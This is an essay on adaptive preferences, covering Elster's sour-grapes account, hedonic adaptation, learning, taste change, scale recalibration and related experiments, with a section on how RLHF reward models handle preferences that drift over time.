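# Telling adaptive preferences from hedonic adaptation, learning and genuine changes of taste

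## Four changes that can produce the same answer

An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk or shifted because an option is, or seems, out of reach. People often stop wanting what they cannot have, and philosophers and economists have argued since the 1980s about how far to rely on what such people say they want. This matters in practice because governments, doctors and companies ask people what they want and how satisfied they are, and then act on the answers. If a person has come to want less because her options are poor, her answers understate what she has lost.

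Other changes can produce the same answers, and some of them are harmless. Telling them apart requires some definitions. A *preference* is a person's ranking of options, which shows up in choices, comparisons or trade-offs. Her *feasible set* contains the options she can obtain or believes she can obtain. A *choice* is what she takes from that set, and a *satisfaction rating* is a number, often from 0 to 10, that she gives for how her life is going. Because she can't choose an option outside her feasible set, her choices are not direct evidence of whether she wants such an option. Her satisfaction rating is limited too, because it doesn't compare her present life with any stated alternative.

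Suppose a woman works as a clerk in her home town (option *a*). She would rather train as a nurse in the city (option *b*), but no college will admit her without a school certificate, which she has no means of getting. She rates her life at 4 out of 10. A year later she is still a clerk, *b* is still closed to her, and her rating is 7. Why did her rating rise, and would she go if a college now offered her a place?

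### The four changes

Her wish for *b* may have weakened over the year. She used to rank *b* above *a*, *b* stayed out of reach, and now she ranks *a* first. This is an **adaptive preference**, and it raises her rating because she no longer has an unmet want. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition on which the change is unconscious. That is close to the account of the philosopher Jon Elster, who compared it to the fox that finds unreachable grapes sour. Accounts differ on what, if anything, makes such a preference defective. They also leave open what she does when the college writes. If her new ranking is firm, she declines. But she formed it because *b* was unavailable, so making *b* available may undo it, and she might refuse on Monday and apply on Friday. A refusal while *b* is still unavailable is therefore weak evidence.

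In **hedonic adaptation**, the feeling produced by a lasting good or bad circumstance weakens over time, but the person's ranking of the options stays the same. Her disappointment was sharp at first and is now dull, so she reports a 7, but she still takes *b* the day it opens. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, review many studies in which people with kidney failure or paraplegia report moods fairly close to those of healthy people, but also say they would make large sacrifices to get the lost function back. They add that adaptation is neither universal nor complete. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that the term covers a range of quite different processes, so "she got used to it" may be only part of the explanation.

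She may instead have changed her preference through **learning**, that is, by discovering something about the options. Perhaps she met some nurses and heard about the night shifts, or found out that her own office promotes clerks after three years. She rates her job higher because she no longer compares it with an idealized picture of nursing. She turns *b* down for a reason that she can give and someone else could check. If the reason proves false (for example, the nurses she met worked on an unusually bad ward), her preference should move back once she finds out.

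The last is **taste change**, a change in what a person values that comes neither from learning new facts nor from accommodating to a closed option. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, mention people who learn to like coffee or chili peppers, or who acquire a passion for opera. The woman may have joined a choir and come to care more about her evenings than about her occupation. She knows no more about nursing than she did, but she declines *b* because she now wants a different sort of life. Ratings need not rise when tastes change. Loewenstein and Ubel describe how a wine connoisseur gets less pleasure from a typical glass than a novice does, yet they suspect that most connoisseurs would refuse to have their old palate back.

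Taste change and adaptive preference are hard to tell apart in this example. She joined the choir because she stayed in town, which she did because no college would have her. The closed option is therefore part of the causal history of her new taste, even if she wasn't trying to come to terms with it. The same problem arises in medical research. Vanier and colleagues describe a patient left with permanent motor deficits by a car crash, for whom good relationships then matter more to quality of life and physical functioning matters less. They call this reprioritization. Whether it is a taste change or an adaptive preference depends on why the weights changed, and a questionnaire that records only the new weights can't show why.

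### A change in the report alone

A fifth possibility is **scale recalibration**, in which the woman's feelings and wants stay the same but she uses the rating scale differently. Vanier and colleagues give the example of someone who rates their chronic back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After going through renal colic, the person rates the same back pain 3, because the worst pain they can imagine is now much worse.

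Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, put the idea into a formula. Let $h$ be how satisfied a person really is, measured on the scale she used at the start. What she reports is

$$R = \frac{h - k}{d},$$

where $k$ is the distance by which the bottom of her scale has moved and $d$ is the factor by which the scale has stretched. At the start $k = 0$ and $d = 1$, so the report equals the feeling. Now hold the clerk's real satisfaction at 4 and ask what would make her report a 7. With the bottom of the scale fixed, $d$ has to fall to 4/7, or about 0.57. The best life she can picture for herself used to sit at 10 and now sits at 5.7 on the old scale. With the width fixed instead, $k$ has to be −3, so the best and worst lives she can picture have both moved down by three points, as they might after a year of watching neighbours lose their jobs.

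A closed option could directly cause the scale to shrink. One widely used survey question defines the top step as "the best possible life for you". If she no longer considers nursing possible, the top step comes down and her unchanged life scores higher. She still feels like a 4, and she still takes *b* if it opens.

How often people recalibrate the scale is an open question. Prati and Senik reconstructed American life satisfaction from 1959 to 2008 using people's ratings of their own past, and found a substantial rise where the original series is famously flat. But they assume recalibration in order to measure it. They acknowledge that changes in feelings and changes in the scale fit the ordinary ratings equally well, and that no study has definitively separated the two. Their correction also requires that people misremember the past by the same average amount after one year as after five.

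Loewenstein and Ubel report a more direct test of recalibration, with the opposite result. Researchers asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people without, to rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. The patients used the scale much as everyone else did, but they gave their own condition higher scores than people without it did. Recalibration does happen, since the same research group found that older people mean something different by "perfect health", but it does not explain every recovery in the ratings.

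| Change | Her feeling about *a* | Her ranking of *a* and *b* | If *b* opens | What could bring the old answer back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive preference | Better | Changed | Declines, perhaps only at first | The opening of *b* itself |
| Hedonic adaptation | Better | Same | Takes it | A fresh disappointment |
| Learning | Better | Changed | Declines | Evidence that the new information was wrong |
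| Taste change | Better | Changed | Declines | Another change of taste |
| Scale recalibration | Same | Same | Takes it | Fixed descriptions for the ends of the scale |

### A wider use of "adaptive preferences"

Some economists use the term much more broadly. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) applies it to any tendency to value one's actual situation more highly than one would from some other situation. Formally, preferences over two bundles of goods, $x$ and $y$, are adaptive if, whenever a person used to $x$ prefers $y$, a person used to $y$ prefers $y$ even more strongly. Von Weizsäcker notes a close relation to Elster's sour grapes, but his definition does not require any option to be closed. *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour* (von Weizsäcker, 2012) gives the endowment effect as a special case. If 50 mugs are handed out at random in a class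 of 100 students, the owners will ask a good deal more for a mug than the others will pay, although every student is free to trade.

On this usage, the clerk has an adaptive preference if a year of clerking has raised *a* in her ranking, whether through sour grapes, a new taste or habit. The term is again neutral. Von Weizsäcker regards such preferences as good news for welfare economics because they prevent a series of apparent improvements from returning a person to where he started. He contrasts them with the preferences of a man who values things less once he owns them. The man sells his piano for €500, misses it, buys it back for €700, and then receives a gift of €200. He saw every step as an improvement, yet he is back where he began. Within his model, von Weizsäcker proves that adaptive preferences in his sense rule out such loops and that the absence of loops implies adaptive preferences.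 This result concerns consistency over time, and it gives no reason to think that a preference which weakened while an option was unavailable is a good guide to the clerk's welfare.

The philosophical literature is also imprecise. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes mental adaptation as an objection both to judging lives by happiness and to judging them by satisfied desires. These objections are separate, because hedonic adaptation is enough to support the first, but the second requires a change in how the person ranks their options.

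### What ratings measure and what trade-offs measure

Kahneman and colleagues drew a distinction that clarifies much of this. *Experience utility* (they write "experienced utility") is how good or bad life feels as a person lives it. *Decision utility* is the value an observer infers for an option from a person's choices, or from what the person would give up for it. Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Every morning he gasps and pulls back his hand, and by the next morning he has forgotten. He is therefore indifferent between the toasters, which gives them equal decision utility even though their experience utility is very different.

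Ratings track experience utility, and trade-offs track decision utility. The clerk's 7 is evidence about how her days feel. To find out what *b* is worth to her, someone has to ask what she would give up for it, such as how much pay. In the medical version, called the time trade-off, researchers ask people how much of their remaining life they would exchange for full health. With hedonic adaptation, the clerk's rating recovers but the amount she would give up for *b* doesn't fall. With an adaptive preference, that amount falls as her rating rises. A researcher with both measures can therefore distinguish these two cases, at least in principle. The measures are much less useful for telling an adaptive preference from learning or a change of taste, because those also reduce what she would give up.

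Both measures have flaws. A rating given afterwards depends on how the person remembers the experience, which can differ from how it felt at the time. Kahneman and colleagues describe a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients in which doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them, chosen at random. The extra minute was uncomfortable but, for many, milder than what came before. The patients who had it experienced more discomfort in total but remembered the procedure as less bad. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, argues that satisfaction surveys are poor evidence of whether people are getting what they want, because people have preferences about things outside their own minds. Decision utility fails when people choose in the heat of the moment or mispredict what a choice will bring. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that no single measure is enough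 and that policy has to combine the two, case by case.

### Human feedback as a training target

Training AI systems depends on answers of the same kind. *Human feedback* means the ratings, comparisons and other reactions from people that developers use to train or judge an AI system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people two or more answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the verdicts to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number. Finally, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring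 answers more likely.

The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, with $r$ for the score, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

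Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. For each comparison, training penalises the reward model by $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scored the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scored it 2 points lower.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this is a binary logit model, a standard tool for inferring utility from choices. The score therefore estimates the decision utility of answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reward model as a proxy that developers train from comparisons, and notes that the labels may come from people, other AI systems or automatic checks.

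Only the difference between two scores matters, so scale recalibration has little effect on comparisons between answers. An annotator who becomes stricter about everything still picks the same answer from each pair. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on such rankings and keep ratings as extra information. Recalibration can still affect the data when a product asks for a thumbs up or down on a single answer.

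A change in the ranking does not cancel out, but the formula cannot represent it because the score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the date. Suppose an annotator compares a blunt answer with a warm one twenty times over a year, picking the blunt one the first ten times and the warm one the last ten. The best-fitting scores are equal, so the reward model predicts that she is equally likely to pick either answer, although she clearly preferred the blunt one in January and the warm one in December. Lambert observes that reinforcement learning grew up around fixed rewards, while human preferences constantly drift, and adds in *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course that they drift during labelling as well as after it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that fitting one score to people who disagree can act as a hidden social welfare function, an unstated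 rule about whose preferences count. The same thing happens when one score is fitted to a person who disagrees with her earlier self.

If developers collect new comparisons and train again, the December answers will override the earlier ones. Whether they should depends on why the answers changed. Imagine a careers assistant that learned from the clerk's answers. It would look for ways into nursing if trained on last year's answers, but drop the subject if trained on this year's. It should drop the subject if she has learned what nursing is like. But if her disappointment has merely faded, she still wants to go into nursing, and a system that relied on her higher rating would fail her. Taste change and adaptive preference are harder cases because they raise the question of which of two rankings has authority. A *legitimate preference change* is one that gives the later preference authority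 over the earlier one, and philosophers dispute the criteria. Some doubt that adaptation is even the right thing to look for. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), for example, objects to the weight that moral and political philosophy puts on it. The comparisons alone do not give developers enough information to decide when a change in the answers should change the training target.

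## The fox and the factory worker: Elster's account of adaptive preference

Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences began as an objection to utilitarianism, the family of views that a society should satisfy people's wants, or make them happy, as far as it can. In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, Elster (1982) asks why justice should depend on satisfying people's wants if people adjust their wants to what they can get. He gives the example of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he believed he would never have them, so his preference can't justify the arrangement that produced it.

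Elster thinks the problem extends to any theory that relies on people's wants. John Rawls's theory of justice, for example, concerns the distribution of basic goods such as income, rather than of satisfaction, but it still requires preferences to compare one bundle of those goods with another.

Elster considers two kinds of utilitarian separately. An ordinal utilitarian knows only how each person ranks the options, while a cardinal utilitarian also knows how much satisfaction each person gets and can add it up. Elster argues that when preferences are adaptive, the ordinal utilitarian cannot reach an answer and the cardinal utilitarian reaches a bad one.

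### Britain before and after the factories

Historians have long argued about whether the Industrial Revolution made British people better or worse off between 1750 and 1850. They compare wages, illness, deaths and employment. Elster adds that anyone who cares about welfare should also ask what people wanted, because industrialization may have raised their wants faster than their means.

Elster compares three societies: pre-industrial Britain (*x*), industrial Britain as it turned out (*y*), and a Britain in which industry benefits more people, or benefits everyone more (*z*). The numbers below are invented but meet all his assumptions. Each is the total satisfaction that people with a given set of wants would get from a given society.

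| | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pre-industrial wants | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| With industrial wants | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Before industrialization, people live in state *x* and want nothing else. Afterwards they live in state *y*, would hate to go back to *x*, and wish they had *z*. Their satisfaction has fallen from 10 to 6. An ordinal utilitarian can't choose between *x* and *y*, because people's old wants favour *x* and their new wants favour *y*. A cardinal utilitarian has to recommend *x*, because people were more satisfied there.

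Elster rejects that recommendation. He thinks the totals omit a gain for people in *y*, whose wants no longer shrink to fit their circumstances. He calls this a release from adaptive preferences and counts it as a gain in autonomy, even though it brings frustration. He argues that a small loss of welfare can't always outweigh a large gain in autonomy, because if it did, we could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

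The factory workers' frustration might have another source, though. Elster discusses *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of the US Army, which found that soldiers in branches with better chances of promotion were more frustrated about promotion. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that frequent promotions made soldiers expect too much. Elster suggests that the soldiers may instead have allowed themselves to want promotion once it became a real possibility. If Merton's explanation also holds for factory workers, a utilitarian can dismiss their frustration as the product of a false belief, and Elster's example becomes much weaker. He offers two replies but is not fully confident in either, and he admits that this leaves a gap in his argument.

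Brian Barry, reviewing Elster's later book on the subject in the London Review of Books, raised a more basic difficulty. Hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850, so it is unclear whose ranking of *x* and *y* we should consult. We could ask a worker in 1850 whether he would like to live as some Joe Higgins did in 1750. He might say that Higgins's life sounds hard, but he would probably have found it all right if he had grown up as Higgins. The sensible question is whether Higgins was happier, and we can't learn that from a ranking. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, makes a related point about information. Elster's set-up requires villagers who can evaluate a factory society they have never seen, whereas the ordinary utilitarian comparison requires only the 10 and the 6.

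I think these objections damage the historical example more than the original problem. They show how hard it is to say what the villagers would have thought of factories. The fox's case doesn't require a comparison across a century, because the same fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them.

### Learning, character planning and other neighbours

Elster defines adaptive preferences largely by contrast with other processes. In precommitment, a person deliberately closes off options because of a want they already have, as some people do when they marry partly to make leaving harder. In manipulation, someone else shapes the want. Elster doubts that rulers can often do this deliberately. He thinks subjects come to want little because constant frustration is hard to bear, and that the benefit to their rulers is a side effect.

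Wishful thinking changes what someone believes about their situation, while an adaptive preference changes how they value it. Elster's example is an employee who misses a promotion. He might misread the situation and decide that his superiors fear his ability, or he might change his preference and decide that the top job isn't worth having. He might also set out to enjoy the free time that comes with a less prestigious job. Elster calls this **character planning**, which means deliberately shaping one's wants to fit what is possible.

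The fox fits this scheme badly. Elster opens the relevant chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) with La Fontaine's version of the fable, in which the grapes look ripe and the fox calls them too green. That is a false belief about the grapes, so it falls under wishful thinking, and Elster acknowledges that the two can be hard to tell apart. (La Fontaine seems to side with the fox. He ends by asking whether it wasn't better than complaining.)

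Character planning is the contrast that matters most to Elster's moral argument. The Stoics and Buddhists recommended it, and he thinks it can improve a person's welfare without costing her any autonomy. A character planner notices that she is frustrated, understands why, and acts on a wish to have different wants. An adaptive preference forms behind her back, through something more like a drive. Elster suggests that the results may differ too:

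- Adaptive preferences tend to overshoot, so that people want even less than they could have. A planner can in principle aim for the right amount.
- Adaptation usually lowers the value of what is out of reach, while planning tries to raise the value of what is available. A man in a less than perfect marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down or on the good points of the woman who accepted him.

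Suppose this man values his marriage at 5 and the life he missed at 9. He could end his longing by lowering the value he places on the other life to 5, or by learning to value his marriage at 9. Only the second would make him value the life he has more, which is why Elster thinks planning leaves people better off.

But this difference is hard to observe. Mongin points out that ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero, so it can't easily express whether the man came to value one option less or the other more. An observer who sees just his choices learns only that the gap has closed. Mongin also notes that nobody had tested the claim about overshooting, and that real cases are often mixed. A soldier might ask to be sent to the front to become braver, but an unplanned process might then make him far more indifferent to danger than he intended.

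### Moving to the city and back

Elster draws his best-known test from the contrast with learning. He starts from a farm labourer who earns less than a factory worker but prefers to stay in the countryside. The economist Amartya Sen had argued that this reluctance to move may not last, because people's preferences about where to live usually come from past experience. If the labourer moves and after a year prefers the city, he may have discovered what city life is like, or he may just have got used to it.

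Elster distinguishes learning from adaptation by looking at what happens when the original situation returns. If the labourer learned something, going back to the village won't make him forget it, so he should still prefer the city. If he adapted, his preference should change back. Under this **reversibility test**, when a closed option reopens, an adaptive preference reverts and a learned one doesn't.

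Suppose someone prefers the country whenever he lives in the country and the city whenever he lives in the city. His preference reverses with every move, so on Elster's test he hasn't learned anything that settles which is better. This makes it hard to base policy on his preferences, because he opposes each move beforehand and approves of it afterwards. Elster says that if approval afterwards is enough to justify a move, we need not consider preferences at all. A cardinal utilitarian could still compare how satisfied he is in each place, but his rankings don't help to choose between them.

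It is less clear that this person has an adaptive preference. Mongin objects that Elster doesn't separate preferences that depend on a person's situation from preferences that depend on the options open to him. The fox's preference depends on his options. If our man can afford a train ticket, both places are open to him wherever he lives, so his preference depends only on where he is. Elster says the distinction is merely conceptual, because living in the city opens up many kinds of city life and rules out farming. That reply holds for a labourer who can't afford to return. For a man who can leave at any time, "habit" seems a better description. His preferences are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's broad sense, but a lack of options doesn't explain them.

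Elster treats reversibility as a rough guide. Some irreversible changes, such as his example of addiction, have nothing to do with learning, and some learned changes reverse, for instance when a person learns more. Mongin adds that habit and learning can look the same from outside. A farmer who has returned to the land after working in the city may know what he is choosing, or he may simply be attached to what he grew up with.

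A preference that returns when a person's options change may still be adaptive. Elster says that the change may release her from adaptation or simply lead her to adapt again. Suppose a college finally offers the clerk from the earlier example a place, and she wants to be a nurse again. This shows that her preference depended on what was available, but not that she would want to be a nurse whatever her options were, because she may now be adapting to the offer. Elster would look for a sign of release, such as her wanting something still beyond her reach.

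He proposes two further kinds of evidence, neither of which requires anyone to reopen an option. One is the range of a person's wants. If she wants many things she can't have, her wants probably don't shrink to fit her options in general, so we have some reason to trust the wants that happen to match them. (If she wants something and knows that she is free to refuse it, necessity can't explain that want either.) The other is a condition on her rankings. Let $\succ_1$ be her strict preference under one set of options and $\succ_2$ her strict preference under another. Elster tentatively suggests that her preferences are autonomous only if there are no two options $x$ and $y$ for which

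$$x \succ_1 y \quad \text{and} \quad y \succ_2 x.$$

When someone's options change, a strict preference may fade into indifference, or indifference may become a preference, but a strict preference shouldn't reverse. If the fox preferred raspberries to strawberries, giving up on grapes gives him no reason to switch. In another of Elster's examples, a man would rather be free than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside, he most wants to be a guard and least wants to be a prisoner. Losing his freedom gives him no reason to reverse his ranking of prisoner and guard.

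A researcher could apply this condition to the clerk by asking how she ranks hospital nursing against midwifery. If that ranking has reversed since the college turned her away, and she has learned nothing new about either, her preferences fail the condition. However, Elster's two kinds of evidence can conflict. Mongin observes that they do in the Industrial Revolution case, which Elster presents as a release from adaptation. The factory workers want *z*, which they can't have, and this counts in favour of their autonomy. But people used to prefer *x* to *y* and now prefer *y* to *x*, which breaks the condition on rankings and so counts against their autonomy.

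### What is wrong with adapting?

Even if we could identify adaptive preferences perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether to discount them. Elster objects to them mainly because they form through a causal process that the person doesn't control. Barry replies that every desire has causes, as Elster accepts, so Elster needs to explain why this kind of cause is bad. Most of us acquire a taste for what we can get and lose our taste for what we can't. Barry sees no reason to call this irrational; it might be non-rational but lucky. If the fox really believes that the grapes are sour, his fault is that he is deluding himself. But British people in 1850 who cared more for knick-knacks and less for poaching than people had in 1750 were not obviously deluded about anything.

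The philosopher Ben Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy, but thinks Elster's explanation is incomplete. According to Colburn, Elster distinguishes adaptation from character planning in three ways: between changes that are merely caused and changes that a person engineers, between unconscious and conscious changes, and between changes that come from drives and changes that come from meta-preferences (preferences about what to prefer). These distinctions don't always coincide. The clerk might notice her wish to be a nurse fading without trying to weaken it, so the change would be conscious but not engineered. Elster himself mentions people addicted to willpower, who engineer their own wants compulsively.

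Colburn's alternative is **covert influence**. A preference is under covert influence if the person is necessarily unaware of its explanation. The fox could hardly keep thinking the grapes are sour if he told himself that he thinks so only because he can't reach them. A Stoic, by contrast, can say "I gave up wanting this because I couldn't have it" and still not want it. Colburn thinks covert influence undermines autonomy because it makes a preference less the person's own decision. I find this more useful than Elster's contrasts because it suggests telling the person the proposed explanation and seeing whether the preference survives. The result would need careful interpretation, since people can reject a true explanation or accept a false one.

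Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that sour grapes is faulty because it leaves a person's preferences incoherent, whereas character planning leaves them coherent. For example, if the fox still likes sweet fruit, and these grapes are as sweet as the ones he enjoyed last week, he has no reason to rank them lower. A character planner who gives up on nursing by coming to care less about status and more about free time should also think differently about other prestigious jobs with long hours. An interviewer could check whether she does without knowing how the change came about.

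Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many of the preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational. His test is whether the person would endorse the preference if she examined it. The preference need not have begun autonomously, as long as she can keep it autonomously. Breakey discusses this test at length in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) and gives an example that supports it. Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make money from her talent. She is now an adult, free of them, and loves the game. Banning her from playing would harm her, even though her preference began under coercion.

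Reflective endorsement is easier to check than the origin of a preference, but the result depends on how much reflection the test requires. People could endorse contradictory preferences after a quick look, but few ordinary preferences would pass if the test required a searching examination. It also matters whether the person reflects only on the preference or on its history too. The clerk might endorse her love of office work when asked about the work, then hesitate when someone reminds her that it began the week the college turned her down.

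Whether a choice is autonomous matters in practice because it affects how far other people may overrule it. *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew 2024) discusses David Enoch's criterion for identifying choices that are less than fully autonomous. On Enoch's view, such choices lack the usual protection against interference. A test that classed too many choices as less than fully autonomous would therefore justify a good deal of paternalism. Some philosophers avoid tests based on a preference's history. Martha Nussbaum judges preferences by their content, and Dale Dorsey argues that if adaptive preferences are a problem, adaptation can't be the reason.

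### Breakey's defence of giving up

Breakey thinks that much of this dispute comes from using one name for several processes. He distinguishes five, and the clerk could go through any of them:

| Breakey's mechanism | What the clerk might think | Does she still want to be a nurse? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral condemnation | "It would be wrong for me to leave home." | Yes, but she won't act on it |
| Resignation | "What I want makes no difference." | Yes, but she has stopped trying |
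| Hellenistic adaptation | "Wanting it only made me miserable, so I let it go." | No |
| Sour grapes | "Nursing is a bad job for anyone." | No, because of an unfounded belief |
| Emotional besmirching | "Whenever I think of nursing, I think of bedpans." | Yes, underneath |

In three of the five rows her preference remains, though an interviewer might well record that she has no interest in nursing. These rows call for different responses. Someone who thinks that her wants don't count needs to hear that they do. Breakey thinks Elster mostly has emotional besmirching in mind. That would explain why Elster's adaptive preferences are negative, go further than they need to, and vanish quickly when the option appears. If Breakey is right, the reversibility test works best for people who never really stopped wanting the thing.

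Breakey defends only Hellenistic adaptation, which he names after the Stoics and Epicureans. They held that it is unwise to keep desires that have little chance of success. His first reason is happiness. Such a desire brings disappointment when it fails and anxiety while its outcome depends on luck. Wanting can itself be painful, and the pursuit takes time and effort from other things. His second reason is that what is good for people depends partly on human abilities, so children who accept that they will never fly are not mistaken about what a good life is. His third reason is autonomy. Epictetus argued that whoever controls the things you want has power over you.

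He also thinks Elster exaggerates the gap between adaptation and planning. People who tell themselves to grow up, or burn old photographs after a break-up, are shaping their own wants, though far less systematically than a Stoic in training. Breakey goes further and counts some largely unconscious changes as Hellenistic adaptation, provided the person is aware at some level that she is making no progress. He expects most of these preferences to pass Bruckner's test, since nearly everyone thinks their own happiness is worth pursuing.

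That last step seems too generous to me. If feeling happier is enough for endorsement, the test will approve almost any adaptation that works, including adaptation to unjust treatment. Breakey answers that misguided adaptation fails the test. His example, from Epictetus, is girls who learn from the age of fourteen that men value them for pleasure and who put all their hopes in their looks. They don't know what other sources of happiness they have, and they might not endorse the preference if they did. But then the test depends mostly on information about the alternatives, which people with few options are the least likely to have.

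Breakey also argues that an adaptive preference gives a person a genuine reason to accept or refuse something for herself, but no good reason to allocate opportunities to anyone else, because it made sense only in her circumstances. A woman in an illiberal society may reasonably decide that she doesn't want a career. If she concludes that careers are wrong for all women, including her daughters, she makes the fox's mistake. The clerk may likewise turn down a college place, but her refusal doesn't justify keeping the certificate rule that shut her out.

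### Does it happen in experiments?

Elster borrowed his mechanism from psychology, citing Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. In this theory, people are uncomfortable holding conflicting thoughts and change some of them to reduce the discomfort. The basic sour-grapes effect has better experimental support than some of the classic evidence for dissonance.

Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent tested the fable fairly directly in *Greener Grass or Sour Grapes?* (2020), using six experiments with about 1,300 people. In the basic design, participants practised an unfamiliar task, received good or bad feedback at random, and then predicted how happy a top score would make them. People who had received bad feedback expected less happiness from success. When the researchers later gave participants a top score, those who had failed in practice enjoyed it more than they had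 predicted. Because the feedback was random, the groups didn't differ in their original tastes, and a bad practice score was little guide to how pleasant success would be. This is good evidence that failure makes people play down a goal. The effect looks more like besmirching than a lasting change in what they valued, although we can't infer much from a short task in a study about a career that has been closed for years.

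Kristin Laurin studied real restrictions in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). In three field studies, she compared people's responses in the days just before and just after a change took effect: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. Each time, people rationalized the new situation more once it was in force. Everyone had known what was coming, and a few days leave little time for new information or new tastes, so the timing suggests accommodation. But the studies didn't test whether the old attitudes would return if the restrictions were removed.

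Much of the older evidence comes from experiments on choice. A participant rates several items, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates them all again. Typically, her rating of the chosen item goes up and her rating of the rejected one goes down. Psychologists long took this as proof that choosing changes preferences. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same pattern appears even when preferences don't change, as long as ratings are noisy and choices partly reflect what people really prefer.

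Suppose a woman's true values are 6 for a poster and 4 for a lamp, but she happens to rate both at 5 the first time. She chooses the poster because she likes it more. If her second ratings are accurate, the poster rises by 1 and the lamp falls by 1. Her choice revealed a difference that the first ratings missed, though it looks as if choosing pulled the two items apart by 2 points. Chen and Risen checked this by having some participants give both sets of rankings before they chose. The items still moved apart in the direction of the later choice, which couldn't have caused the movement. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a control of this kind, though this doesn't prove that choices never change preferences.

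Another classic method asks people to argue against their own opinion. Dissonance theory predicts that their opinion will shift more if they feel free to refuse, since they can't then blame the experimenter. In 2024 a team led by David Vaidis published a replication with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Participants wrote an essay against their own view, with either a strong sense of choice or little choice, or wrote on a neutral topic. The main prediction was that attitudes would shift more with high choice than with low choice, but the team found no significant difference. Writing against one's own view did shift attitudes compared with writing a neutral essay, but the result gives little support to dissonance theory's explanation. Writing an essay is also quite different from losing an option, and the sour-grapes results don't depend on this experiment.

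Closing an option can also make people want it more. Psychologists call this **reactance**, and Elster discusses a similar pattern as "counteradaptive" preference. In 2012 Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons proposed that the response depends on how final the restriction seems. People who read that a lower speed limit would definitely take effect viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, while people who read that it might not take effect viewed it less favourably. If that pattern holds for larger losses, the clerk's wish to be a nurse might have grown stronger while she thought the college could still make an exception, and begun to fade only once she was sure it wouldn't.

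## Widows, widowers and reported health in India

The best-known evidence of adaptation in development economics is about what people told interviewers about their health, rather than about preferences like that of Elster's fox for grapes. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people in Singur, near Calcutta. Amartya Sen gave the results in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of widows.

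Nearly all of this gap comes from the vaguer answer, "indifferent" health, which 45.6% of the widowers gave and none of the widows did. The two groups reported definite illness at almost the same rate, about 3% of widowers and 2.5% of widows.

Sen thinks the widows were not simply healthier, mainly because of death rates. In *Objectivity and Position* (1992), he notes that Indian women died at higher rates than men up to the age of 35 or 40, yet typically reported no more illness than men and sometimes much less. Many widows are older than 40, though. Jensen (2005), in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, also reports that Indian husbands are about six years older than their wives on average, and that widowers remarry far more often than widows (60% against 10% in one estimate for rural Mysore). The men who were still widowers in 1944 may therefore have been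 older than the widows, and sicker than the men who had remarried, so part of the gap in reported health could be real. Still, it is hard to believe that a year after a famine not one widow was even slightly unwell.

Later data give little sign that Indian widows are unusually healthy. In 2002 Jensen surveyed 1,477 households with an older member and calculated body mass index from physical measurements. Among the higher castes, widows averaged 19.4 and other women 20.6. Among the scheduled tribes, who are much poorer, the two groups hardly differed. Reed, Hossain and colleagues, in *Widow and Widower Mortality in India*, used a 2004–05 survey with a follow-up seven years later that recorded who had died. Between the ages of 25 and 59, widows and widowers both had a higher risk of death than married people, by similar amounts. These findings make a twentyfold difference in ill health look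 implausible, though they don't show how healthy the people of Singur were in 1944.

### The healthiest state reports the most illness

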